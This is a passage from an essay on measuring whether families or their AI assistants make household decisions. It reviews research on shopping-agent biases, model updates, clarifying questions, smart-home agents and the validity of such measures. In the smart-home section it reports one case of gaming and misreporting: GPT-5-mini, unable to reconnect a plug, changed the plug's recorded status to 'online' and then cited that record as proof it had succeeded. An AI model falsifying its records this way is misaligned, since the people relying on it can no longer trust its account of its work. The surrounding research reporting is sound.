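Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, ran both kinds of check on AI shopping agents. They built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and the agent chose one from a screenshot of the page. The listings came from Amazon and covered eight product categories, from toilet paper to washing machines.

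In the first set of tests, the agent had to stay within a budget or find a particular colour or brand, and only one product qualified. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never failed. Claude Sonnet 4 failed only on colour, in 3.8% of trials.

The researchers then told the agents that the shopper had no particular requirements. They shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels. To separate the effects, they fitted a conditional logit model, which gives product j in trial i a score:

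V(i, j) = position + labels + b₁ ln(price) + b₂ rating + b₃ ln(reviews) + θ(j)

Here θ(j) is the product's own appeal, and the probability that the agent chooses it is

P(i, j) = exp V(i, j) / Σ exp V(i, k)

where the sum covers all eight products. The table shows some of the estimated coefficients.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
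| First column instead of fourth | −0.297 | 1.122 | −0.264 |
| "Overall Pick" label | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
| "Sponsored" label | −0.135 | −0.248 | −0.263 |
| Price (logarithm) | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| Rating, per star | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |

All three models preferred cheaper and better-rated products, as most shoppers would, but position also affected their choices. If all eight products were identical and position had no effect, each would be chosen 12.5% of the time. With these coefficients, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the product in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and the one in the second column of the top row about 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top raised its chance of being chosen about as much as halving its price.

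Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference for these two models. For Gemini, it weakened the effect of position but did not remove it. The agents followed an added instruction to prioritise price much more closely. Under the original instructions, a 10% price cut raised the odds that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product by about 20%. With the added instruction, the same cut raised the odds by 81%, though products in the top row still had an advantage.

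The agents mostly followed the shopper's decisions, but a product's position on the page influenced the choices the shopper had left open. That gives some influence to whoever arranges the page. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a shop and sellers that learned by trial and error to exploit such biases. Consumer surplus, the quality of a purchase minus its price, fell by 37%, and position bias alone produced a fall of 29%. The simulated shopping agents had the biases built in, so the result shows what a shop could do but isn't evidence that any shop has done it. Still, it is a reason not to attribute every choice the family left open to the assistant.

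### Shopping tests from 2026

Newer models have replaced those that Allouah and colleagues tested, and results from 2026 disagree about how much order still matters. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 sessions by five AI models with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people. They were still less likely to inspect products lower in the list, but the effect was smaller than for people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also found that most models showed little position bias when choosing from randomly ordered options, and that people showed more.

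*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found larger effects in a question-answering test. The first page of search results always contained the same documents, but the top result supported either the right answer or a wrong one. Putting the document supporting the wrong answer first made nine of ten models give that answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, only one showed a detectable order effect. The two conditions differed in more than one way, but a household assistant normally has to search for itself, so the larger effects may be more relevant.

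Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured influence in money. This shows how much such a bias could cost a family, which a percentage does not. They gave AI models two matched products, added a sales claim to one, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. With GPT-4o, "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset a price increase of 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 product. Six of the additions they tested won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, yet the price increases they offset ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

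The same method can measure how much more an assistant would pay for a product because it is listed first. This premium was at most 3.2% for the models that responded strongly to price, 14% for GPT-4o mini, and over 80% for two models that largely ignored price. These models are old, and choosing between two nearly identical products is simpler than most shopping. Still, a household study could use the method to report how much extra an assistant would spend for a reason nobody in the family had given.

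Shuffling a list would miss a bias towards particular brands, because the assistant would pick the same brand wherever it appeared. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models chose between a real brand and fictional ones with equal specifications. In a check with products such as cables and batteries, they picked the real brand in every valid trial, but switched once another product showed a quality advantage. Researchers should therefore swap brand names between otherwise identical products as well as change their order.

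### When an update changes the shopping

A company sometimes runs a similar experiment unintentionally when it replaces the model behind its assistant. If the assistant starts buying a different toothpaste, although the family's instructions and the shop's products are the same, then the family had not settled which toothpaste to buy, and both the old and new models helped make that choice. Counting how often the family overrides the assistant might never reveal this, because the family may be content with either toothpaste.

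Allouah and colleagues repeated their tests with the same products after Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, and found that purchases shifted considerably. The most frequently chosen toilet paper changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft, and the Fitbit Versa's share of fitness-watch purchases fell by 25.1 percentage points. The preview version had slightly favoured the bottom row of the page, but the official release favoured the top.

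The agents in this test had no requirements to follow, so they were as free as possible to choose what to buy. A model update should change purchases much less when the instruction is "buy Colgate" than when it is "buy toothpaste". Researchers could save a family's standing rules and the shop's pages, then run each rule many times with the old and new models. The rules whose purchases changed most would be the ones that left the most for the model to decide.

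However, a changed purchase shows that the assistant was deciding only if both the old and new purchases satisfy the instruction. If Anna asked for strawberry toothpaste and the old model bought mint but the new one bought strawberry, the update corrected a failure to carry out her choice. An unchanged purchase doesn't prove that the family chose it, because both models may pick the same famous brand. The test therefore gives a minimum for how much the assistant was deciding.

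The effects of an update are harder to interpret in a real home, where prices, stock and seasons also change. If a company updates the assistant in some households a few weeks before others, researchers could compare the two groups over those weeks.

They would also need to know when the model changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes product drift, in which a provider replaces or removes a model, from version drift, in which it changes the safety filters, default settings or infrastructure around the same model. Providers make these decisions alone and may not announce them, and the model's name may stay the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with GPT-4o that found a strong effect in all eight runs in May 2026 and none in June, with the same procedure and model identifier. The paper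 infers that the provider had updated the model without announcing it.

Running a fixed set of test orders every week would help detect such changes. When Allouah and colleagues repeated their experiment after about seven weeks, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 gave very similar results, but Gemini's preference for the top row had grown.

### Whether the assistant asks

An assistant can leave a choice to the family by asking about it. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether 20 AI models do this, and also tests them for five other kinds of behaviour that the researchers think support people's agency. For each kind, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 simulated requests, and the researchers kept 500. Another model, o3, graded each reply by starting from 10 points and deducting some for each fault on a list. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

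| Dimension | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 12.8% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Respects a person's unusual values | 41.6% |
| Correct Misinformation | Points out a false claim | 30.7% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the person | 38.7% |
| Encourage Learning | Guides a learner without giving the answer | 30.5% |
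| Maintain Social Boundaries | Declines to act as, say, a partner or financial adviser | 37.2% |

Twelve of the 20 models scored below 10% on asking clarifying questions. The best, an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 66.9%, but its score dropped when the researchers added almost anything to the request, such as a word limit. A family's assistant could likewise stop asking questions because somebody told it to keep its messages short.

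When simulated users asked models to make a major decision for them, the models typically expressed hesitation but then recommended a course of action. Among OpenAI's models, scores ranged from 2.1% for GPT-4.1-Mini to 48.8% for o3. The requests concerned matters such as whether to quit a job, so the scores are weak evidence about who makes smaller household decisions, such as what to have for dinner.

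In a separate study, 468 people graded 900 of the replies. The grades from o3 agreed moderately with the people's average grades (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). One person's grades agreed less with everyone else's (0.32). Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users would rather get a quick answer based on assumptions than be asked a question. A newer platform, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), combines criteria from 26 benchmarks and tests longer conversations, which are closer to how families would use an assistant.

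An assistant that doesn't ask about unstated requirements can get the task wrong. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), seven models completed an average of 51.8% of shopping tasks correctly when at most one requirement was implicit, and 27.2% when at least three were.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) examined when AI agents ask for permission. Most of its 156 scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature, such as whether the user requested the action or whether anyone can undo it. Ten models from 2026 judged whether to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. When the instruction didn't request the action, every model was less likely to choose to act, by 78 to 100 percentage points. Making the action irreversible reduced the rate by 17 to 63 points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference, which could matter to a family whose assistant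 sends messages.

Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looked only for certain words and phrases. It matched human judgments in 69% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models, but its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. An assistant could similarly get a high accuracy score on a household test without responding to what the family asked for.

All ten models also asked less often when they had to carry out the task than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways. Even so, researchers should watch what a household assistant does in a test account instead of asking it what it would do. In a separate test of three models, a clear written rule about when to ask produced correct decisions at least 97% of the time, so families could benefit from stating explicitly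 which choices they want to keep.

### Nine models in the same home

Switching to another company's model tests the same thing as updating the current one. In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) put nine models in charge of the same simulated home during power cuts. The home ran on Home Assistant and could draw power from an electric car. Each model had to prepare for the cut, keep important devices running, and restore everything afterwards.

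The models' behaviour varied widely. With four hours' warning, six models added about 20 percentage points to the car's charge, roughly what its default setting would have added anyway, while Qwen3.8-27b added 40. After the power returned, the share of faults the models fixed ranged from 20% for GPT-5-nano to 96% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

The researchers also used an automatic tool to rewrite the system prompt, the background instructions that a developer gives a model. With six of the nine models, the new prompt left more charge in the car but less power for important devices. Qwen3.8-27b went from meeting 84% of those devices' needs to meeting 62%, while the charge left in the car's battery rose from 20% to 28%. A family escaping a wildfire might prefer the second result, but a family with somebody who needs a breathing machine at night might not. Neither family would normally see or choose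 the system prompt, so researchers should record it and test how much it affects the results.

Researchers should also check outcomes independently. GPT-5-mini, for example, could not reconnect a plug, so it changed the plug's recorded status to "online" and then used that record as evidence that it had succeeded.

All the results come from one simulated home, and the nine models tested did not include the strongest current ones. The results show that the choice of model can change what happens in a home, but they don't show how much the strongest models would differ.

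### When members want different things

Varying one person's instruction doesn't show what happens when two people disagree. *SMH-Bench* compares smart-home tests by features such as automation, clarification and memory, but has no category for conflicts between household members. A prototype in *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) had trouble even with one person's competing wishes. If someone wanted a room both cool and quiet, it turned on the air conditioner because its design didn't account for noise.

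Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) describes a study of conflicts between a user and an advertiser, in which 23 models helped people book flights. Fifteen of the models favoured a more expensive sponsored option in over half of cases. A household test could replace the advertiser with a second family member and count how often the assistant follows each person's wishes.

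For a temperature, the score could be

s = (result − Ben's wish) / (Anna's wish − Ben's wish)

which is 1 if Anna gets her way and 0 if Ben does. Suppose Anna wants 21°C, Ben wants 18°C, and the assistant sets 20°C. Anna scores 0.67, so the assistant seems to favour her. But if they swap wishes and it still sets 20°C, she scores 0.33. Her average is 0.5, and the assistant favours warmth, not Anna. Every test should therefore include the swapped version.

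Researchers could also vary who set up the assistant and who spoke last. The invented scores below are Anna's averages after swapping wishes.

| | Anna spoke last | Ben spoke last |
|---|---|---|
| Anna set up the assistant | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Ben set up the assistant | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Setting up the assistant raises Anna's average score from 0.20 to 0.80, while speaking last raises it from 0.40 to 0.60. This assistant would reproduce the unequal control that researchers found in homes with simpler devices. Further versions could change the members' ages or how often each has talked to the assistant before.

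Choices without a midpoint, such as fish or pasta, need separate counts of how often the assistant follows each person's wish, compromises, or asks the family. Whom it asks also matters, because if it always takes disagreements to Anna, she has the final say even if it never sides with her on its own.

An equal score isn't always the right result. Clara's nut allergy should outweigh Ben's liking for walnuts, and her parents may want their limits on her spending to apply even if she keeps objecting. The family could agree on these rules before the test. Researchers could then report separately how often the assistant follows them and what it does when no rule applies.

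### What tests without a household leave out

These experiments show how an assistant responds to particular instructions, but not how often families give such instructions. Researchers can't reliably estimate that frequency with simulated people. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which itself used synthetic shoppers, warns that simulated users are not dependable substitutes for people in general, and that the product an agent selects doesn't show how much a person benefits.

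Most of the shopping tests also use an agent that knows nothing about the shopper. After a year with Anna's family, an assistant might choose coffee based on what it remembers they like, and the order in which the shop lists its products might hardly affect the choice. Researchers could check this by copying the family's account, including its memory and standing rules, into a mock shop with no real purchases. They would need permission from everyone whose information is in the account.

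Even a perfect copy of the account would leave out the family's reactions. Anna might notice the new toothpaste and add a brand to her rule, or Clara might finish the tube before anyone else sees it. Researchers can use the mock shop to test whether an update would change the purchase, but they would have to observe the family to learn whether anyone would change it back.

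## What a valid measure would require

A count of overrides, a survey answer and a suggestion effect can each be accurate without showing who makes a household's decisions. A measure has construct validity if it measures the attribute, or construct, that researchers want it to measure. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), psychologists prioritize construct validity because they study abstract things such as personality with noisy tools such as survey questions. Who is in charge of a home is a similarly abstract attribute.

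Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, point out that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. A thermostat log with four overrides is good evidence that people changed the temperature four times, but poor evidence that they control the heating. An interpretation can fail because the score leaves out part of what it is meant to measure, as override rates leave out every option the assistant never showed. It can also fail because the score varies for unrelated reasons, such as the weather.

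AI makes results harder to interpret. Peh and colleagues design tests for job candidates who may use an AI model, and some candidates will simply paste in the task and send back the answer. If the AI alone succeeds with probability c, and the person's own skill would bring success with probability F, the overall chance of success is

P = c + (1 − c)F

and the result carries only 1 − c/P as much information about the person as it would if the AI alone always failed. Suppose researchers judged Anna's family by whether its weekly menus met its requirements. If the assistant gets 95% of menus right by itself and the parents fix half of the rest, P is 0.975, and a menu carries about 3% as much information about the parents. The better assistants become, the less a well-run home reveals about the people in it.

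Researchers have to define what they want to measure before they choose a method. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes starting with a loose background concept, making it precise, and only then moving to an instrument and its measurements. Here the loose concept is "who is in charge at home". A more precise version would be the share of decisions that the assistant settles for each member of the household, weighted by importance. It would separate the decisions that the member knowingly handed over from those that the member did not.

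### Seven requirements

A measure fails if two households differ in who decides but get the same score. Looking for such pairs is a good way to find out what a valid measure requires.

A valid measure has to distinguish a family that accepts most suggestions because its assistant has learned its tastes from one that accepts them because nobody reads them. Both families may override 4 suggestions in 100, so the override rate alone cannot distinguish them.

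A valid measure must distinguish families that chose to delegate decisions to the assistant from those that drifted into it without noticing. Among families that don't read the assistant's grocery suggestions, some will have discussed it and agreed to leave the groceries to the assistant, while others will have slipped into doing so. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes how small acts of delegation together transfer agency. Telling the two groups apart therefore requires a history of the arrangement, not just the latest approval.

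A valid measure has to cover who sets the options as well as who chooses among them. For example, two couples may choose with equal care among three holidays, although one couple found the three themselves and the other got them from the assistant. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the related point that keeping the final choice to use AI-written material does not by itself give people control over the action it carries out.

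A valid measure would weight decisions by their stakes, because an assistant that picks 200 groceries has less influence over a child's life than one that picks a school. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they note that people can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. The weights can't be based on money alone. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people's answers about AI agents in everyday life and work reflected how much they valued taking part in an activity, as well as trust and financial benefit. If Ben enjoys choosing the wine, he loses something when the assistant chooses it, even if it picks a better bottle.

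Chin and colleagues add that control is relative to a particular person or group, so one member of a household can have it while another does not. An average over Anna, Ben and Clara would hide this, so the measure should report each of them separately.

A valid measure should also test whether people can take back the decisions they have handed to the assistant. Chin and colleagues count the ability to change one's goals as part of control. Two families may leave their menus to the assistant in the same way, but one could resume planning meals within days, while the other no longer remembers how to change the settings.

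Finally, the measure must stay accurate when a company uses it as a target. A company that wanted to report that people approve 99% of purchases could have its assistant ask for approval more often. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who receive too many such requests may start approving them without much thought. In that case, the reported figure would rise even though the family had less real authority over its purchases.

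### How the methods compare

The ratings below are judgements. "Partly" means a method can meet the requirement only with additions, such as separate accounts or further questions.

| Requirement | Surveys | Override logs | Transcripts | Provenance records | Planted errors | Varied suggestions | Varied instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates learned tastes from unexamined approval | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
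| Separates chosen delegation from drift | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Covers the setting of options | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Weights decisions by stakes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Reports each member separately | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Tests whether people can take decisions back | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly |
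| Survives being used as a target | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Surveys are more useful here than their reputation suggests, because only people can say what matters to them and which decisions they meant to hand over to the assistant. But people can be sincerely wrong. *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy* describes one version of this, "autonomy self-deception", in which people believe they are competent while becoming dependent.

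Override logs and transcripts are the easiest measures to manipulate. Tests with planted errors are harder to manipulate if outsiders plant the errors, because the obvious way for a company to raise the share of errors the family catches is to make the assistant's mistakes easier to notice, which would be good for the family.

No existing method fully distinguishes delegation that people chose from delegation they drifted into, or fully tests whether they can take decisions back. A measure built only from these methods would be weakest on those two points.

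### Delegation as a use of authority

A family that has stopped checking its assistant's work might reply that it has lost nothing. Parents who hire a babysitter don't lose authority over their evening. A family that leaves the groceries to an assistant and stops thinking about them has likewise decided how to run its home. On this view, low involvement shows how much a family delegates, but not whether it is still in charge.

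The strongest support for this reply is the argument in *Choosing Not to Choose* (Sunstein, 2014) that an institution may be acting paternalistically when it insists that people make choices they would rather not make. Whether active choosing is better depends largely on how much effort the decision takes and how much harm a mistake would do. For a tired parent buying pasta, the effort can easily outweigh the harm. Losing control in one area also need not mean losing it overall. *Autonomy by design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) examines agency within particular domains of action, and a parent who gives up control over shopping may gain control over the weekend.

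In *Ghost-Written Lives*, the philosopher Michael Garnett offers a reason to doubt that people keep their autonomy just because they chose to delegate. He discusses an imaginary Deferential Wife, who happily wears the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants. Nobody forces her. Many people feel that she lacks autonomy, but it is hard to say why. If autonomy means rule by one's true self, her deference may come from that self. If it means having correct values, it is unclear why somebody with mistaken values fails to govern herself.

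Garnett's solution is that self-rule also means not being ruled by others. He defines practical deference as a disposition to treat another's wanting something as an especially weighty reason to bring it about, whatever it is. Someone who lives this way is ruled by others, even if she chose to be. Garnett compares her to a soldier who freely enlists and then has to obey orders. The soldier has autonomy in choosing that life (second-order autonomy) but less autonomy from day to day (first-order autonomy). If Garnett is right, a family could freely choose an arrangement that leaves it with less self-rule, and a measure of its daily involvement in decisions would still capture a real aspect of its self-rule.

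However, most reliance on a household assistant is not deference in this sense. Garnett contrasts the wife with a patient who follows a doctor's advice. If the patient learns that the doctor believes medicine Y is best but recommended medicine X out of spite, the patient will take Y, because the patient is relying on the doctor's judgement rather than following the doctor's wishes. Anna relies on the assistant in the same way if she buys the cereal it recommends because she thinks it has probably worked out what Clara likes. One could check this by telling her that the manufacturer paid for the recommendation and seeing whether she still wants the cereal. Garnett allows that relying on somebody's judgement can sometimes undermine autonomy too, but he does not say when.

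He also describes a woman who only appears to defer. She has always wanted a grand, conservative life, and she married a man who wants the same. If he proposed moving to a beach hut in Bermuda, she would look for another husband. Similarly, a family may appear to defer to its assistant when the assistant is only suggesting what the family already wanted. Varying the suggestions is a way to tell the difference, because a deferential family would keep following them as they changed. The test works only for choices people care about.

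Another philosophical approach, taken in Westlund's *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, connects autonomy with being answerable for the motives on which one acts, and rejects the idea that it depends on a "true" self. Anna would do well by this standard if she could say why she leaves the groceries to the assistant and would think again if Ben objected. But giving fluent reasons is not enough, because, as Garnett notes, people can cite convincing reasons for what they really do out of deference. A better test would be to give Anna a new fact, such as a rise in the family's food bill, and see whether she reconsiders.

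The delegation objection is therefore valid against any measure that treats low involvement as a loss, but researchers still need to find out whether anybody delegated. Anna never replied to the offer to restock the breakfast cupboard, so she was not exercising her authority when the assistant restocked it.

### Evidence of chosen delegation

*Self++* (2026), a design framework for AI in virtual and augmented reality, proposes that delegation always be explicit, revocable and open to renegotiation. A household measure could check whether delegation in the home meets these conditions.

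| | Chosen delegation | Unnoticed drift |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Somebody gave or accepted the rule before the assistant used it | The assistant inferred the rule from habit or silence |
| Scope | People can roughly describe what the assistant decides | Their description omits much of what the record contains |
| Limits | They keep some decisions, or set a budget | The assistant decides more each month, though nobody widened its role |
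| Return | They change the rule, and the next action follows the change | They don't know how to change it, or the old rule returns |
| Renewal | They look through a month of decisions and keep the arrangement | The decisions surprise them, and they change it |

A family may meet only some of these conditions. Parents who never formally agreed to the arrangement might look through the month's purchases and be delighted. That would be good evidence that they accept the arrangement now, but not that they chose it. A test of willingness to pay, like the one with grocery vouchers, can help with doubtful cases.

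Delegation by one person also doesn't count as delegation by the household. If Anna set the rule, Clara may be living with an arrangement that only Anna chose.

### Simulated households with known habits

A new measure needs testing on cases where researchers already know the answer. Real families rarely provide them, but simulated ones can.

*Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent* (Li and Nakahara, 2026) tests its measure against a known answer. An AI agent proposes charts of semiconductor manufacturing data, and a simulated analyst accepts, rejects or changes each one. The paper sets the analyst's tendency to accept proposals in advance, then calculates over-reliance (accepting bad charts) and under-reliance (rejecting good ones) from the interaction log alone. As the tendency was raised from 0 to 1, over-reliance rose from 0 to 1 and under-reliance fell from 1 to 0, so the measure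 recovered the tendency without using its preset value.

The result was clearest for an analyst with no expertise. When the analyst knew more, under-reliance hardly changed with the tendency to accept. A household measure could similarly work for people who know little about food but fail for keen cooks, so the simulations should include both.

Li and Nakahara also tested whether an agent that remembers corrections needs fewer of them, a question similar to why overrides fall. Over five sessions, the number of interventions needed to reach a set standard fell from 2.18 to 0.70. With the memory off, it rose from 1.95 to 2.47. Without the memory-off run, easier data in the later sessions could have explained the fall.

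Researchers could simulate a household under each of the three explanations for the fall from 20 overrides to 4. Each simulated family would receive planted errors in month 6, and would also receive the month 1 suggestions again without knowing they were old. The expected results follow from the earlier assumptions about how often people look at suggestions, how often suggestions fit, and how often people recognise a planted error when they look at it.

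| Simulated family | Overrides per 100 in month 6 | Planted errors caught | Overrides per 100 when month 1 suggestions return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant has learned | 4 | 70% | 20 |
| People have stopped looking | 4 | 14% | 4 |
| Tastes have moved | 4 | 70% | 4 |

The override count is the same for all three families, but the other two columns together distinguish them. A measure that could not sort these families correctly from their logs would hardly be worth trying on real ones. Passing would be only modest evidence for a measure, because simulated people do only what their designers thought of. Li and Nakahara say that their study does not show what the measures reveal about real analysts. Real families would also notice summer salads reappearing in December. Nor can the test show whether the assistant or something else changed a family's tastes.

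A similar check is possible with people. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) reports tests of two questionnaires with 409 participants. As expected, participants rated human partners as the most cooperative, followed by a rule-based agent and then an agent trained by reinforcement learning. In a household study, researchers could randomly assign families either an assistant that asks before every purchase or one that never asks. A sound measure should show more unexamined purchases in the second group.

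### Agreement between methods and over time

Nobody can observe real authority directly, so a measure of it is valid only if different pieces of evidence fit together. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) explains this using a nomological network, a theory of what a measure should correlate with, what it should be distinct from, and how stable it should be across settings.

If the share of planted errors a family catches is a valid measure, families with higher catch rates should also spend longer reading the assistant's suggestions and more often report having looked at them. They need not be happier with the assistant or eat better, and if the catch rate mostly tracked satisfaction, it would be measuring the wrong thing. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) adds that a valid measure should predict relevant events, so a family's catch rate should predict whether it notices the assistant's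 real mistakes.

The methods should not all agree. A couple might read every suggestion and still depend entirely on the assistant's shortlist, so a high catch rate is compatible with the assistant having a large influence on the options. When results conflict with expectations, the theory may be wrong rather than the measure.

Repeating a measurement shows how much of it is noise. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between households. If one week's score has reliability ρ, the average of k similar weeks has reliability

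kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If one week of data has a reliability of 0.4, averaging four weeks raises it to 0.73, and reaching 0.9 takes about 14 weeks. This calculation holds only if habits stay the same throughout, so a long measurement period can average away the change that researchers are looking for.

A household study needs to cover several kinds of decision, because Peh and colleagues note that people's scores in performance tests depend heavily on which tasks they happen to get. Recording more weeks of grocery decisions would not show who makes the decisions about holidays. The AI's own randomness is another source of error, and Peh and colleagues recommend recalculating what the AI achieves alone after any change of model. A measure can also be highly reliable without being valid. For example, a family that never reads the AI's suggestions would have a very steady override rate, but that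 rate would not show who makes the decisions.

### A week without the assistant

The most direct way to test whether people can take decisions back is to have them try. In a small test, each household member tries to change one standing rule, and researchers check whether the next purchase follows the new rule. In a larger test, the household spends a week without the assistant.

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) explains that people who do worse without a tool may simply be missing a useful tool. To show that using it has changed them, researchers have to compare them with similar people who have a different history of use, because people change over time anyway.

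Suppose researchers randomly give half of a group of families an assistant now and promise it to the rest in a year. Just before the year is up, both groups manage 30 routine tasks without one. The families that have been using the assistant miss an average of 9, compared with 2 in a normal week, while the waiting families miss 6. Only 3 of the first group's 7 extra failures are likely to come from having relied on the assistant, because anybody would miss the other 4 without help.

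Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues review studies in which using AI affected later unaided work in different ways. In a classroom experiment, AI tutoring greatly improved students' performance during practice but produced no detectable gain on a later exam taken without it. An observational study of colonoscopies found that doctors detected fewer growths without AI after working with it routinely. In another study, trainees who had received AI advice reproduced the AI's systematic bias in later decisions, although they were slightly more accurate on other cases. These studies are weak evidence about meal planning because they involve skilled tasks with right answers. They are still a good reason to record several outcomes from the trial week, since a family could remember every appointment and still plan exactly the meals the assistant would have suggested.

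The family's purchases are also informative. If the family goes back to the foods it bought before it had the assistant, the suggestions were probably changing its purchases more than its tastes. If it keeps buying the newer foods, its tastes may have changed, or it may be copying last week's list.

One week without the assistant may be too short, since people can eat what is already in the house and put off decisions until it returns. Repeating the test over a month would show whether old habits come back. Reminders about medicines and allergies should stay on throughout. Families could also suspend the assistant for one kind of decision at a time, which would be easier and would show which decisions they can go back to making themselves.

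### One family's profile

The table combines invented results for Anna's family from two five-month periods, each long enough for 30 planted errors and 100 trial dinners.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides per 100 suggestions (Anna, Ben, Clara) | 8, 6, 6 | 3, 1, 0 |
| Planted errors caught | 21 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Suggestion effect at dinner | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Cereal choice left to the assistant | 4 of 6 bits | 6 of 6 bits |
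| Standing rules that a parent had given or accepted | 3 of 3 | 5 of 9 |
| Members who could change a rule | Anna, Ben | Anna |
| Holiday and school plans that a parent compared with options found elsewhere | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The family checks its routine suggestions much less than it did, and its dinners follow the assistant's order more closely. Better suggestions may explain some of the fall in overrides, but they can't explain the missed errors. The parents still look into major plans properly. They chose to hand over some of the routine work, but four of the nine standing rules did not come from such a choice. Ben has lost the ability to change rules, which Clara never had.

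A single score would hide most of the difference between who makes routine decisions and who makes major ones. Suppose the people in a household make 30% of its routine decisions, such as which groceries to buy, and 95% of its major ones, such as which school to choose, while the assistant makes the rest. If 97 of every 100 decisions are routine and all count equally, the people's score is 32%. If major decisions carry 80% of the weight, it is 82%. If the two kinds carry equal weight, it is 62.5%, but a household where people make 95% of the routine decisions and 30% of the major ones would get the same score.

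This problem arose in Li and Nakahara's calculations. Changing the weights in their quality score could change whether the analyst scored better with the agent or alone. The share of settings in which the pair outperformed both the analyst alone and the agent alone rose from 35% to 67%.

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) uses a single scale to rate about 250,000 chatbot conversations, from 1, where the AI acts alone, to 5, where the human has complete control. It puts 72% of them at level 4, "human leads, AI assists". Anna's Sunday conversation could well get a 4 because she set the limits, even though the assistant named every dish. A single scale is useful for comparing large numbers of conversations, but it is too coarse for one family. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes each agent by a profile of capacities, such as planning and learning, instead of ranking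 agents on one dimension. A profile also suits a household better than a single score.

More evidence could change the verdict on Anna's family. The fall from 21 to 6 would mean little if the second set of planted errors turned out to be harder. If the parents had agreed in writing to stop checking groceries, the fall would suggest that they were following their plan. If Clara said in private that she was glad not to be involved anymore, her zero would be less worrying, but her inability to change a rule would still be a concern. The last row would no longer be reassuring if the options "found elsewhere" came from a search tool run by the assistant's maker.

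### Who sees the results

Reporting each person separately creates a privacy problem that large surveys don't have. If the household's total is 20 overrides, Anna and Ben can work out Clara's number by subtracting their own. Removing names doesn't prevent this in a family of three. Interviewees in *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026) described trouble with shared accounts and with private messages that reached other people. A teenager who expects her parents to see her answers may say that she is content, and a partner who reads that the other wants more control may use it in an argument.

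Researchers could show each person only their own results and publish figures only for groups of households. Parents should not get to see their child's answers in return for giving consent. Employees also need protection. The domestic workers He and colleagues interviewed said most contracts didn't specify how an employer would store or share smart device logs, or even which AI features were on. A nanny should know these details before a study begins, and she should not lose her job for refusing to take part.

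The company behind the assistant has an interest in the outcome, because it benefits when families hand more over to the assistant. It also holds most of the records. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns of arrangements in which people have no meaningful control and are there mainly to absorb liability, and a log full of Anna's approvals could protect the company in this way.

Much of the research comes from such companies. For example, two parts of Google funded *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026). This doesn't make the results wrong, and companies sometimes publish unfavorable findings. Sharma and colleagues, who used conversations with Anthropic's Claude, found that the potential for disempowerment had increased over time. But a company can choose which measure to report, and Anna's family could look either firmly in charge or barely involved depending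 on which of the seven rows it picked.

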